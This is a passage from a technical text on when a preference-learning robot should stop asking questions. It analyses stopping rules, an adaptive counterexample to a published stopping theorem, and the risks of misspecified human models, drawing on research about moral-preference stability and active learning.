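Another common rule is to ask until the uncertainty is small enough, for example until the entropy is below 0.5 bits. If the person wants speed, two "fast" answers at the start bring the entropy down to 0.107 bits, and the robot can stop. If the person wants care, correct answers bring the entropy towards 1 bit, which is the uncertainty about the cat, so the robot never reaches the target.

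The robot could reach the entropy target only through the person's mistakes. If the "fast" answers ever outnumbered the "slow" ones by two, the robot would be 99% sure of A and would stop. With a careful person who errs 10% of the time, the chance that this ever happens is $(0.1/0.9)^2$, or 1 in 81, and the robot would be wrong when it stopped.

Rules that subtract a price from the benefit of the answer do stop. At a price of 0.25 bits per question, the robot would already have stopped after the first "slow", when the gain fell to 0.211 bits. A rule based on the value of information also stops, because one more video cannot change what the robot does. In the home with a cat, the results after three "slow" answers are:

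| Rule | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask ten questions | 3 asked, 10 allowed | Seven more questions |
| Ask until the entropy is below 0.5 bits | 1.014 against 0.5 | Never stops if the person keeps answering "slow" |
| Stop when the gain is below the price | 0.003 bits against 0.25 | Stops |
| Stop when the value is below the price | 0 against 0.2 units of reward | Stops |

### Stopping when questions have become much less useful

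A designer who doesn't want to decide how useful a question must be to be worth asking can compare each question's score with the first one's. The survey program of Xu and colleagues scores questions by how well they predict a person's other answers, and stops when the best remaining score falls below a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the best score at the start. They chose $\varepsilon$ using a separate group of respondents. If the cup robot used information gain as its score and $\varepsilon$ were 10%, the threshold would be 0.053 bits, and the robot would stop after the second "slow".

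On the World Values Survey, the program stopped after 8.1 questions on average. Asking ten raised its accuracy by 0.32 percentage points, which was not significant. The program could ask at most ten questions, so the stopping rule saved only about two. Most of the reduction from the full questionnaire came from choosing the questions well.

Xu and colleagues compared the rule with standard adaptive testing, which places each person on a single scale and stops when the standard error of that position is below 0.30. This uncertainty target had a similar problem to the 0.5-bit target above. On PrimeX, a survey of Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world, the median standard error never fell below 0.61 within ten questions, so adaptive testing asked almost as many questions as it was allowed. The new rule stopped after about a quarter of the 33 available questions and predicted the remaining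 answers about as well as adaptive testing did.

The uncertainty target worked as intended on a third dataset, in which simulated users compared meals. It stopped after 10 of 20 comparisons and achieved 93.4% of the improvement that adaptive testing achieved with all 20. The new rule used 14.7 comparisons and achieved 95.6% of its own full improvement.

A relative threshold fails if the first score is zero. Suppose earlier customer records had ruled out A before the robot asked anything. Every video would have a gain of zero, and the threshold, 10% of the first score, would also be zero. No score could fall below it, so the robot would keep showing videos. If the program estimated its scores from random samples, sampling error might make the first score a tiny positive number, and the robot would stop at a random moment. Using a fixed minimum score as well as the fraction would prevent both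 problems.

The rule also doesn't account for how much effort each question takes or how important the decision is. The number of questions is the same whether each takes the person a second or a minute.

### Stopping when the best option is known

A machine that only has to make a choice can stop asking once it has identified the best option, even if much else remains uncertain. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) proposes such a rule for choosing among $n$ options. The person compares two options at a time and states how many times better one is than the other. After every answer, the program, ALEC, ranks the options again. It then has the person compare the top-ranked option with the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it. Once the top-ranked option has been compared with all the others, ALEC moves on to the second-ranked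 option.

The program stops when the leader is probably good enough. Let $\varepsilon$ be the loss the person would accept, for example 5% of the best option's worth. For each rival $j$, the program computes the probability that $j$ beats the leader by more than this, and adds these probabilities to get a total $U$:

$$U = \sum_j F\!\left(\frac{\ln(1-\varepsilon) - d_j}{s\,\sqrt{R_j}}\right)$$

Here $d_j$ is the logarithm of how many times better the leader seems than rival $j$, $s$ estimates the size of the errors in the answers, and $F$ is the Student $t$ distribution function, which turns the ratio into a probability. $R_j$ measures how indirectly the answers connect the leader and rival $j$, and equals the electrical resistance between them if every comparison were a one-ohm resistor.

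Suppose the leader seems 1.5 times as good as a rival, $s$ is 0.3, and the person has compared each only with the same third option. The resistance is then 2, and the rival's probability is about 14% (treating $F$ as a normal distribution). Comparing the two directly lowers the resistance to 2/3. If the estimates stayed the same, the probability would fall to about 3%.

The program stops when $U$ is at most 10%. In an example with seven drinks, six starting comparisons ranked water first. After two more answers, the sum for a tolerance of zero had fallen from 0.353 to 0.049, so the program could stop after 8 of the 21 possible comparisons. Water also came first when the researchers used all 21.

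The probability remains valid although the program chooses its questions adaptively, because each choice depends only on earlier answers.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek simulated choices among 11 and 15 options, with a tolerance of 5% and a limit of $2n$ comparisons beyond the first $n$. The rule saved between 11% and 36% of the additional comparisons. It stopped between 28% and 70% of the runs, and the others reached the limit. The loss exceeded the tolerance in at most 9.5% of the runs it stopped, just under the intended 10%. With a more optimistic assumption about the errors, this figure rose to over 17% when the answers were very noisy. With the rule, the program found the best option about as often as with a fixed budget of at least the same average length, and slightly more often in some cases with little noise. No people took part, so the benefit for users remains to be shown.

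The paper also gives a certificate that doesn't depend on probabilities. An option that wins all its direct comparisons can still lose when the program uses every comparison, because the other answers may contradict the direct ones. The certificate rules this out when the contradictions are small and the winning margins large enough. But this condition is very strict. With 11 options, even a leader that wins every comparison by 9 to 1 qualifies only if the answers are about three times as consistent as the usual standard requires. With 11 or more options, the certificate covered at most 0.2% of the options that had won all their direct comparisons. But in all the main simulations, at least 82.7% of such options also won when the program used every comparison.

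Such a rule lets the cup robot stop at once in a home without a cat, because B and C both recommend a slow carry by the shortest route. In the home with a cat, the wide route has a 50% chance of being 20% worse than the near one, so the rule is never satisfied, however many videos the person watches. The robot asks useless questions until it reaches its limit. It needs a second rule that stops the questions when they no longer help.

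### A theorem about stopping

Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that subtracting a price from the information gain is the best possible rule. Let $c(Q)$ be the price of a query in bits, and let $r^*$ be the best available difference:

$$r^* = \max_Q \bigl[\, I(h; y \mid Q) - c(Q) \,\bigr]$$

According to their theorem, the robot should stop if and only if $r^*$ is negative.

One half of the proof is easy. If $r^*$ is positive, the robot can expect to profit by asking that query and then stopping, so stopping now is not optimal. (If it is zero, the robot loses nothing by asking.)

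For the other half, suppose $r^*$ is negative and take any $k$ queries with answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$. The information from all the answers is the sum of what each adds to the ones before it:

$$I(h; y_1, \dots, y_k) - \sum_i c(Q_i) = \sum_i \bigl[ I(h; y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) - c(Q_i) \bigr]$$

Because of diminishing returns, an answer adds no more on average after other answers than it would add now. Replacing each term on the right with the query's present gain minus its price therefore does not lower the sum. Each new term is at most $r^*$, so the total is at most $k\,r^*$, which is negative. Any further series of questions would thus have a negative net gain on average.

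The proof is correct for a list of queries fixed in advance. Like the guarantee for greedy questioning, it doesn't account for an adaptive robot, which can pick a query that has become more useful after the answer it received.

### A plan that the theorem misses

A small calculation shows that the theorem fails for adaptive questioning. Suppose a person wants the robot to move fast, move slowly, hold the cup high or hold it low, and cares about only one of these. The four preferences are equally likely, so the robot has 2 bits of uncertainty.

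Asking the person which feature matters has a gain of 0.50 bits, because the answer is right 89% of the time. The robot can also show two videos that differ only in speed. If speed matters, the person's choice reveals with certainty whether they want more or less of it. Otherwise they pick at random. The robot considers both choices equally likely, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. The choice is random under half the hypotheses, so an average of 0.5 bits of that entropy is noise, and the gain is 1 − 0.5 = 0.50 bits. A comparison of heights has the same gain.

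If a question must gain at least 0.6 bits to be worth asking, every question falls 0.1 bits short, so by the theorem the robot should stop at once. But suppose the robot asks which feature matters and then asks the person to compare two videos that differ on the feature they named. That feature matters with probability 0.89, so the comparison now gains 0.89 bits.

| Plan | Information | Price | Difference |
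|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which feature matters | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Compare speeds | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Compare speeds, then heights | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| Ask which feature matters, then always compare speeds | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| Ask which feature matters, then compare on that feature | 1.39 | 1.20 | +0.19 |

All the plans fixed in advance lose, as the proof shows. The adaptive plan gains, and would at any query penalty below 0.69 bits. When the penalty is between 0.50 and 0.69 bits, the rule stops a robot that should keep asking.

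Even the cup robot, which asks the same question with every pair of videos, provides a counterexample. With a threshold of 0.25 bits per question, the rule stopped the robot after one "slow". Suppose the robot instead shows one more pair, and then another only if the person answers "fast". The first of these pairs has a gain of 0.211 bits, and there is an 18% chance of a "fast", after which the second would have the original gain of 0.531 bits. The expected gain is 0.211 + 0.18 × 0.531 = 0.307 bits. The robot would ask 1.18 questions on average, so it needs a gain of 1.18 × 0.25 = 0.295 bits to justify them. The expected gain is slightly higher than this, which contradicts the theorem.

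### Which guarantees remain

The missing condition is adaptive submodularity, which extends diminishing returns from fixed sets to adaptive plans. Golovin and Krause (2010) introduced it in *Adaptive Submodularity*. A problem is adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of a query can never rise as answers come in, whatever the answers are. They proved that, for such problems, a machine that always picks the best next query is competitive with the best adaptive plan.

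Information gain does not have this property, because a query can become more useful later. In the example above, the gain from comparing speeds rises from 0.50 to 0.89 bits when the person says that speed matters. If information gain did have the property, the stopping theorem would also hold, because a query that is not worth asking now would not be worth asking at any later point in any plan.

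In the later journal version of their work, Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that information gain is submodular but not adaptive submodular, and they no longer claim that greedy questioning comes close to the best sequence of questions. They still repeat the stopping theorem with the same proof, as Bıyık does in his thesis, even though the lack of adaptive submodularity is an equally strong objection to that theorem.

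Part of the theorem still holds. When the best question's gain exceeds the threshold for asking, another question is worthwhile if that threshold, in bits, is set correctly. When every question's gain is below the threshold, no list of questions fixed in advance is worth asking, but a plan that chooses each question based on earlier answers might be.

Stopping is also certainly correct when every query has a gain of exactly zero. No answer can then change the beliefs, so every gain will still be zero after any number of further questions. The cup robot is in this position once A is completely ruled out. The fault in the theorem therefore does no harm when the hypotheses are truly indistinguishable, though it does matter when the gains are small but positive.

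For those cases, the robot can use an upper limit. No plan can yield more information than the entropy between the classes of indistinguishable hypotheses, and any plan that asks something incurs the penalty for at least one question. The robot can therefore safely stop if this entropy is below the smallest penalty for a question. After two "slow" answers, the entropy is 0.095 bits, so stopping is certainly right if the penalty is 0.1 bits or more per question. In the example with speed and height, the entropy is 2 bits, far above the penalty of 0.6, so the limit doesn't justify stopping.

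### Answers that change a decision only together

A rule that subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of information has the same fault, but worse, because it can fail even when the questions are fixed in advance. Suppose the cup robot has heard one "slow" in a home without a cat and is 90% sure that the person wants a slow carry. The right speed earns a reward of 10 and the wrong speed earns 0, so a slow carry has an expected reward of 9. The person is now tired, and their answers are right only 80% of the time.

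If the person answers "fast", the probability of "slow" falls from 90% to 69%, and the robot still carries the cup slowly. It also carries the cup slowly if they answer "slow". Neither answer changes the decision, so the question has no value and the robot stops asking under this rule, whatever the penalty for asking.

Two "fast" answers would lower the probability of "slow" to 36%, and the robot would switch, raising its expected reward from 3.6 to 6.4. This happens 10% of the time, so the two questions together add 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28 to the expected reward. The robot needs to ask the second question only if the first answer is "fast", which has a probability of 26%, so it asks 1.26 questions on average. The plan is therefore worthwhile if each question reduces the reward by less than 0.22.

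An information gain of zero is a much stronger reason to stop than a value of zero, because it means that nothing the robot can ask will ever help. If the value is zero but the gain is positive, the next answer would change the robot's beliefs but not its decision, and several such answers together might change the decision. The robot cannot distinguish these cases using only the value of the next question, so it should also calculate the gain.

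### Planning several questions ahead

The remedy is to plan ahead. Let $V_0(b)$ be the expected reward of the best action under beliefs $b$, and let $W_n(b)$ be the best the robot can expect if it may still ask up to $n$ questions. With no questions left, $W_0(b) = V_0(b)$. Otherwise

$$W_n(b) = \max\Bigl\{\, V_0(b),\;\; \max_Q \Bigl[\, \sum_y P(y \mid Q)\, W_{n-1}(b_y) - c(Q) \Bigr] \Bigr\}$$

where $b_y$ stands for the beliefs after answer $y$. The first term is the reward for acting now. The second is the result of asking the best question and continuing in the best way after each answer. The robot stops if the first term is at least as large.

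In the example with the tired person, suppose each question reduces the reward by 0.1 and the robot may ask two. If the first answer is "fast", the expected reward is 6.92 for acting at once and 8.0 for asking again, or 7.9 after subtracting 0.1 for the question, so the robot would ask again. If the first answer is "slow", the robot would act, with an expected reward of 9.73. The expected reward for asking the first question is therefore 0.26 × 7.9 + 0.74 × 9.73 − 0.1 = 9.15. This is higher than the 9 expected from acting without any questions, so the robot should ask.

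This calculation quickly becomes too large. In the film task with 190 possible pairs, each step has 380 combinations of question and answer. Two steps have 144,400 combinations, three have about 55 million, and ten have more than $10^{25}$. Bıyık and colleagues point out that planning an adaptive sequence of queries is in general NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, so they choose one question at a time. Boutilier's 2002 elicitation method planned whole sequences, but such methods need approximations for all but small problems.

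A designer can avoid much of the computation needed to look ahead. If the value of perfect information is below the penalty for asking one question, no plan can be worthwhile and the robot can stop without looking ahead. Otherwise, it needs to look ahead only when it would stop under the one-step rule. Evaluating repeated use of the same question also takes little computation, because only the number of answers of each kind matters. For example, ten answers to a two-way question can form 1,024 sequences but give only 11 totals.

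Looking a few steps ahead can still miss a useful plan. If the robot were 99% sure of "slow" and the answers were 80% accurate, it would take four "fast" answers in a row to make it switch, so planning three questions ahead would show no benefit from asking. But the loss is small, because four questions would be worth only 0.025 in total, and even perfect information only 0.1.

### A test that the rule could hardly fail

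Bıyık and colleagues tested their stopping rule on the same four simulated tasks that they used to compare information gain with volume removal. In all four, the rule stopped near the point where the total information gained, minus the penalties for the questions asked, was highest. The result was similar when every question had the same penalty.

This is weak evidence, because the outcome follows almost directly from the set-up. The researchers tuned the penalty for each question on similar simulated users so that the robot would stop about when learning levelled off, and they used the same penalty to calculate the total. If the gain falls steadily, a running total of gain minus penalty peaks when the gain drops below the penalty, whatever the penalty's size. The test does show that the gain fell smoothly enough for one penalty value to suit most of the simulated users.

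The experiment also could not have revealed the fault in the theorem, because it compared different stopping points along the sequence of questions the robot chose greedily. In the adaptive plan with speed and height, a greedy robot goes wrong at the first question, and only a comparison with a robot that plans ahead would show the loss.

The criterion for levelling off is also a problem, because it only required the accuracy of the learned weights to stay nearly constant for a few questions, which could happen at any level of accuracy. If the cup robot learned from videos without a cat, its accuracy would level off once it had learned the right speed, while the weight for the cat was still unknown. A designer who tuned the stopping rule at that point would get a robot that stops asking on time but takes the wrong route half the time if it has to guess between B and C.

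### What the robot should record when it stops

A robot may stop asking before it has learned enough. If its model of the person is right, the value of perfect information when it stops shows whether it has learned enough. For the robot that cannot separate B from C, this value is 0 in the home without a cat and 1 for every cup in the home with one.

A positive value can still have two different causes. The robot that was 90% sure of "slow" could also gain 1 from perfect information, and more videos could provide some of that. For the robot in the home with a cat, no number of videos could provide any. To separate the causes, the designer can calculate what the robot would gain if someone revealed only the class $c$ that contains the true hypothesis:

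$$\sum_c P(c)\,\max_a \sum_{h \in c} P(h \mid c)\,u(a,h) \;-\; V_0$$

This is the most the available queries could be worth. It is 1 for the robot unsure about speed and 0 for the robot unsure about the cat. The rest of the value of perfect information is the loss from ambiguity that these queries cannot resolve.

| Situation | Value of perfect information | Value of knowing the class | What to do |
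|---|---|---|---|
| B and C remain, no cat in the home | 0 | 0 | Stop and carry the cup |
| 90% sure of "slow", no cat in the home | 1 | 1 | Ask more if the price is low enough |
| B and C remain, cat in the home | 1 | 0 | Stop, take the wide route and look for another kind of query |

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's program already records something similar. Along with its choice, it reports the final probability bound and whether it stopped because the bound was low enough, it had reached its limit, or no comparisons were left. A user can then see whether the recommendation met the standard or the program stopped because it could ask no more questions.

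The robot can also stop asking provisionally. It keeps B and C with their probabilities and repeats the calculation when something relevant changes, such as the home, the available queries or the penalty for asking. If the robot stopped in a home without a cat and the family later gets one, the value of perfect information rises from 0 to 1. If the robot can now ask whether it may pass near the cat, with a penalty of 0.2 for asking, it should ask before it carries the next cup and take the wide route until it has an answer.

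## When the model of the person is wrong

The cup robot computes information gain by averaging over the hypotheses on its list and the answers that its response model predicts. When it computes a gain of zero, the conclusion that no query can help therefore depends on the list and the response model being right. The value of perfect information also depends on the list, because it is the value of learning which hypothesis on the list is true.

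The model of the person can be wrong in three ways. The person's true wishes may be missing from the hypotheses, the response model may predict the wrong answers, and the person's wishes may change during the questions.

### A wish that is missing from the list

Suppose the person cares only about how high the robot holds the cup, and always picks the video with the lower cup. None of hypotheses A, B and C includes height. If height and speed vary independently in the videos, the person's answers are random with respect to speed.

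The robot still treats each answer as evidence about speed. One more "slow" than "fast" makes it 90% sure that the person wants care, and a lead of two makes it 98.8% sure. If the robot only asks questions with an expected gain above 0.1 bits, it stops as soon as one answer leads by two, because the expected gain is then only 0.030 bits. When the person answers by coin toss, this takes four questions on average. The robot ends up nearly certain which speed the person wants, but its conclusion is random. Half the time the first two answers agree, so the robot stops after two questions with a record that looks like a perfectly consistent person's.

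Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem. If the answers are as random as coin tosses, there is an 82% chance that one answer leads by at least two after 20 questions. Biologists who reconstruct family trees of species have the same problem. *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident* shows that when the competing models are almost equally wrong, Bayesian methods tend to support one of them with high confidence and reject the others.

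If the answers happen to favour "fast", the robot's entropy, information gain and value of perfect information are all close to zero, as they would be for a robot that has learned everything it needs.

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) analyses a learner that discards hypotheses as answers come in. If none of the hypotheses is true, the learner has to discard them more cautiously so that it keeps the closest approximation. The guarantee requires that this approximation's error be no larger than the learner's target error. Caution wouldn't help the cup robot, because no hypothesis about speed or cats closely approximates a preference about height.

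### A wrong response model that breaks a tie

A machine can also go wrong when the true hypothesis is among those it considers. Suppose the robot works in the home with a cat and gives B (passing near the cat is fine) and C (keep away from the cat) a probability of 1/2 each. Its videos show no cat, but some show the cat's empty basket. The designer assumes that under C the person picks the video in which the robot stays further from the basket 75% of the time, and that under B they pick either video equally often. In fact, people don't care about an empty basket and pick at random under both hypotheses, so their answers can't distinguish B from C, and the odds should stay even.

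Under the designer's model, each "further" multiplies the odds of C by 0.75/0.50 = 1.5, and each "nearer" multiplies them by 0.25/0.50 = 0.5. One of each multiplies them by 0.75, so random answers gradually shift the odds towards B. If the person picks "further" 70% of the time, perhaps because that video usually appears on the left, the answers shift the odds towards C.

| Number of answers | Belief in B if half are "further" | Belief in B if 70% are "further" |
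|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 0.997 | 0.05 |

The robot takes the near route when its belief in B exceeds 0.8, so ten random answers can send it past the cat. It then expects a reward of 8.1 but gets 5 on average, less than the 8 it would get from the wide route. The rule that answers never change the odds between indistinguishable hypotheses holds only if the response model is right.

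The harm from a wrong response model depends on the kind of error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that someone can construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming random mistakes works very badly when the person is short-sighted. In many cases, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better.

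A mistake about which options the person had can be especially harmful. In the most extreme case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. The cup robot could make a similar error if the fast video failed to load. Someone who wants speed would then have to pick the slow one, and the robot's belief in A would fall from 0.5 to 0.1.

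### Answers that change from day to day

The calculations so far assume that the person's wishes stay the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how stable people's answers are by asking which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many dependants they had. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the features changed to make the repeats harder to recognise.

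The researchers analysed data from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. On pairs where almost everyone agreed, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they departed from it around 10 to 18% of the time, according to the paper's summary. The averages for individual pairs are lower, at 5 to 10% in the first study and 12 to 14% in the second. If someone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will differ 24% of the time.

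Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause, because people took longer over their unusual answers (13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 for one of the pairs). Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and found that answers changed most often when the two patients had similar scores. These close calls also reveal the most about where a person draws the line between patients.

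The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for random answers when two options are nearly tied, so such changes don't prove that anyone's wishes changed. Models fitted separately to each session give better evidence. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. Models of an artificial judge that followed one fixed rule throughout agreed on 89%, and models of two different people agreed on 73%.

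In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20% of the time. Models fitted to sessions further apart in time agreed less, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers also trained models to predict each participant's answers. The error rate for the 153 people who were less stable than average in both their answers and their fitted models was 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 who were more stable in both. In three of four tests, the less stable group also became harder to predict as they answered more questions after training.

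Many of the other participants came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. If they did so because they were tired, their earlier answers are a better guide to what they want, but if they were working out what they think, the later ones are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and also need people's reasons.

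A machine that has stopped asking may not detect a change. If the cup robot has heard "slow" ten more times than "fast", it would need ten more "fast" answers to bring A back to even odds with the careful hypotheses. But by then the gain from asking about speed is almost zero, so the robot would not ask.

### Chosen and random questions with simulated moral judges

Before the larger study, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues had used simulations to test whether such problems cancel the advantage of choosing questions (*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, 2024). Most of their simulated judges scored each case by a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features and picked the case with the higher score. A program asked each judge to make between 5 and 50 comparisons, fitted a weighted sum to the answers, and predicted the judge's answers to 1,000 new comparisons. The researchers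 averaged the results over 50 judges.

The experiments compared random questions with two active methods. One, the boundary method, picks the comparison whose predicted answer is closest to changing. The other is BALD, the information-gain method of Houlsby and colleagues. The final fit used the same kind of model in every case, so any difference in results came from the choice of questions.

| Problem | Results compared with random questions |
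|---|---|
| Wishes change once, 5 features | BALD often recovers and overtakes within 10 to 20 questions |
| Wishes change once, 10 features | Both active methods are often no better, and sometimes worse |
| The judge uses a decision tree | BALD is slightly better after 30 questions if there are many features; with few, neither method is better |
| The importance of some features depends on others | Both active methods are better after 30 questions if there are few such interactions |
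| The program lacks some of the features | The advantage shrinks as more features are missing |
| Noise in the response | BALD is better even when the noise is strong; the boundary method is better only when it is weak |
| Noise in the preferences themselves | Hardly any advantage at almost any noise level |

In the tests where the judges' wishes changed, both active methods were ahead until the change. Some judges then dropped all features but one, some went from one feature to all of them, and others switched to entirely new weights. Active learning did worst when there were ten features and the judge switched to new weights. It also recovered poorly when the change came after 20 or 30 questions, because by then it had based many of its choices on answers that no longer applied.

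The two kinds of noise differ in whether a clearer question helps. Response noise adds a random number to the difference between the two scores, so it mostly affects close calls. BALD tends to avoid questions whose answers would be mostly noise, while the boundary method seeks out close calls, which probably explains their different results. With preference noise, the judge draws slightly different weights for every comparison:

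$$\text{difference in score} = (w + \varepsilon) \cdot \Delta$$

Here $w$ are the judge's typical weights, $\varepsilon$ is the random part and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two cases. Doubling $\Delta$ doubles both the true difference in score and the noise, so a larger difference between the cases doesn't make the answer more reliable.

Choosing questions therefore helped when there were few features, when the program's model was nearly right, or when the noise affected only the response. In most of the other tests it did about as well as asking random questions, so the main loss was the extra computation. But the judges followed simple formulas, and Keswani and colleagues say studies with people are needed. The kidney studies with human participants did not compare chosen questions with random ones.

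### A wrong model also chooses the wrong questions

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) explain in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that active learning uses its model both to interpret the data and to decide which data to collect. In one of their tests, the machine fits a straight line to measurements of the curve $y = 1 + 2x - 0.5x^2$.

Suppose the machine can measure anywhere between $x = 0$ and $x = 4$. If the relationship were a straight line, measurements at the two ends would be the most informative about its slope. But the curve has a height of 1 at both ends and 3 in the middle. A line through the ends is flat at 1 and has an average squared error of 2.13, while the best straight line is flat at 2.33 and has an error of 0.36. More measurements at the ends would not improve the fit, but measurements at random points would bring it close to the best line.

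A robot can make the same mistake with preferences. If it assumes that reward rises or falls steadily with speed, it will expect to learn most from asking people to compare very fast carries with very slow ones. Someone who likes a medium speed best might answer these questions at random, and the robot would have no reason to show them a medium-speed carry.

Tang and colleagues multiply the information gain by a factor that favours questions typical of the situations where the machine will use its model:

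$$I(h; y \mid Q)\left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{D_{\text{after}}}{D_{\text{before}}}\right)$$

$D$ measures how much the questions asked so far differ from those situations, before and after adding $Q$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight that difference gets. On the curve, this rule did better than both ordinary information gain and random measurements. A version that also favours measurements likely to offset the model's error did better still, and had the lowest error in two other simulations, one about locating signal sources and one about modelling drug levels in the body. None of these tests involved preferences.

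### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

A robot could also try to notice that all its hypotheses are wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose that it should estimate the reliability $\beta$ from the person's behaviour instead of fixing it in advance:

$$P(\omega, \beta \mid x) \propto P(x \mid \omega, \beta)\,P(\omega, \beta)$$

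where $x$ is what the person did and $\omega$ are the reward weights. If some weights explain the behaviour well, a high $\beta$ fits best. If no weights do, the behaviour looks almost random and the probability shifts to low values of $\beta$. The robot can then ask for clarification or ignore the input. All weight vectors must have the same length, because doubling the weights and halving $\beta$ would leave every prediction unchanged.

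The same idea works for comparisons. If the person who cares only about height has answered "slow" ten times and "fast" ten times, those answers are about 27,000 times more likely under coin tossing than under a preference about speed with a 10% error rate. But if the robot stops after two identical answers, they are about three times less likely under coin tossing than under such a preference. The robot then gets no warning that its model is wrong, because it stopped before collecting the answers that could reveal the error.

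Bobu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people had to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. Distance from the person's body was not among the features, and when people had to keep the cup away from themselves, the robot's confidence was low for all weights.

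The method failed when a missing feature was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some demonstrations that avoided the person's body also stayed away from the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop mattered. The method can also raise false alarms. People who had to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, but the robot's model predicted that they would lower it immediately, so a single demonstration could look unreliable. All 12 together still identified the right feature.

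In a second experiment, 12 other people corrected a moving robot by pushing it. With the new method, the robot learned less from pushes that it could not explain. This significantly improved its behaviour when the correction concerned a feature missing from its model, and made no significant difference otherwise. The robot avoided learning something false from those corrections, but it did not learn the preference behind them.

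### Repeated questions, held-out answers and other replies

A low $\beta$ can mean that the robot's model leaves out something the person wants, or that the person is distracted. Repeating questions can help distinguish the two. Someone who cares about height will usually give the same answer when shown the same pair of videos again, even if their answers look random to a robot that considers only speed. If answers are right 90% of the time, two answers to the same question agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% if the person answers by coin toss. Over ten repeated questions, the expected number of agreements is about eight in the first case and five in the second.

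Repeating a question with the left and right videos swapped also reveals a habit of picking one side. Repeats cannot reveal a bias that affects both answers in the same way, and a repeat in the same session is unlikely to show that someone's wishes change from day to day. If the person recognises the question, they may simply repeat their earlier answer.

Another check is to set aside some of the person's answers and test how well the machine predicts them. These held-out answers should come from randomly chosen questions or from the situations where the machine will act. Otherwise, a poor result may only mean that the machine chose hard questions, and a good result may not carry over to other situations. Each held-out answer takes the person as much effort as any other, but the machine doesn't learn from it. Even perfect predictions cannot show which combination of wishes and biases the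 person has if several combinations produce the same behaviour.

The check also has to be independent of the model it tests. Oh and colleagues trained language models with automatic judges in place of people. Models trained with a weak judge often won more than 90% of that judge's comparisons, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than ten percentage points.

People can also report a problem if the question lets them. In the interviews about kidney allocation in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants said they needed more information, which might change their judgment. Four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their reasons. A forced choice between two patients would have recorded none of this. A "cannot say" answer can show the machine that it is asking about the wrong thing, and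 an "other" answer lets the person name the missing wish.

These answers have drawbacks too. Some people will choose "cannot say" to save effort, and the question then yields little information. The response model also needs a probability for the new answer under each hypothesis, and a wrong probability adds error. Someone has to read whatever people write under "other" and turn it into new hypotheses.

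### The objection to random questions

A designer can also choose some of the questions at random. The drawback is that the person may have to answer questions that are uninformative under the model. If someone will answer only ten questions and two are random, the machine will learn little from a fifth of the answers when the model is right.

But the designer can't use the model to decide whether the check is worthwhile, because the check also tests the model's estimate of what a question is worth. The designer has to weigh the reward lost by asking against the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose five random questions reduce the person's reward by 1 unit in total. The designer thinks there is a 5% chance of an error that loses 3 units per cup, as in the example with the empty basket, and that the questions would reveal it half the time. The expected gain from asking is then 0.05 × 0.5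 × 3 = 0.075 units per cup, which makes up for the lost unit after 14 cups. The questions aren't worth asking for a single cup, but they are for a robot that will work in the home for years. The 5% is a guess, and the robot's own probabilities can't replace it, because they all assume that the model is right.

A few random questions reveal little about whether the model fits one person, since even a correct model with a 10% error rate will mispredict about one answer in ten. A manufacturer could instead ask 100 customers one random question each. If the model should predict 90% of the answers but predicts only 75%, the difference is five standard errors, far too large to be chance. This would show that the model is wrong for many customers but not which ones, so the robot would still need to repeat questions or offer an "other" answer to find out what a particular person wants.

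Choosing videos at random still reveals nothing about the cat if none of the available videos shows one. The robot could learn about the cat by asking an open question, such as "Is there anything else I should know before I carry the cup?"
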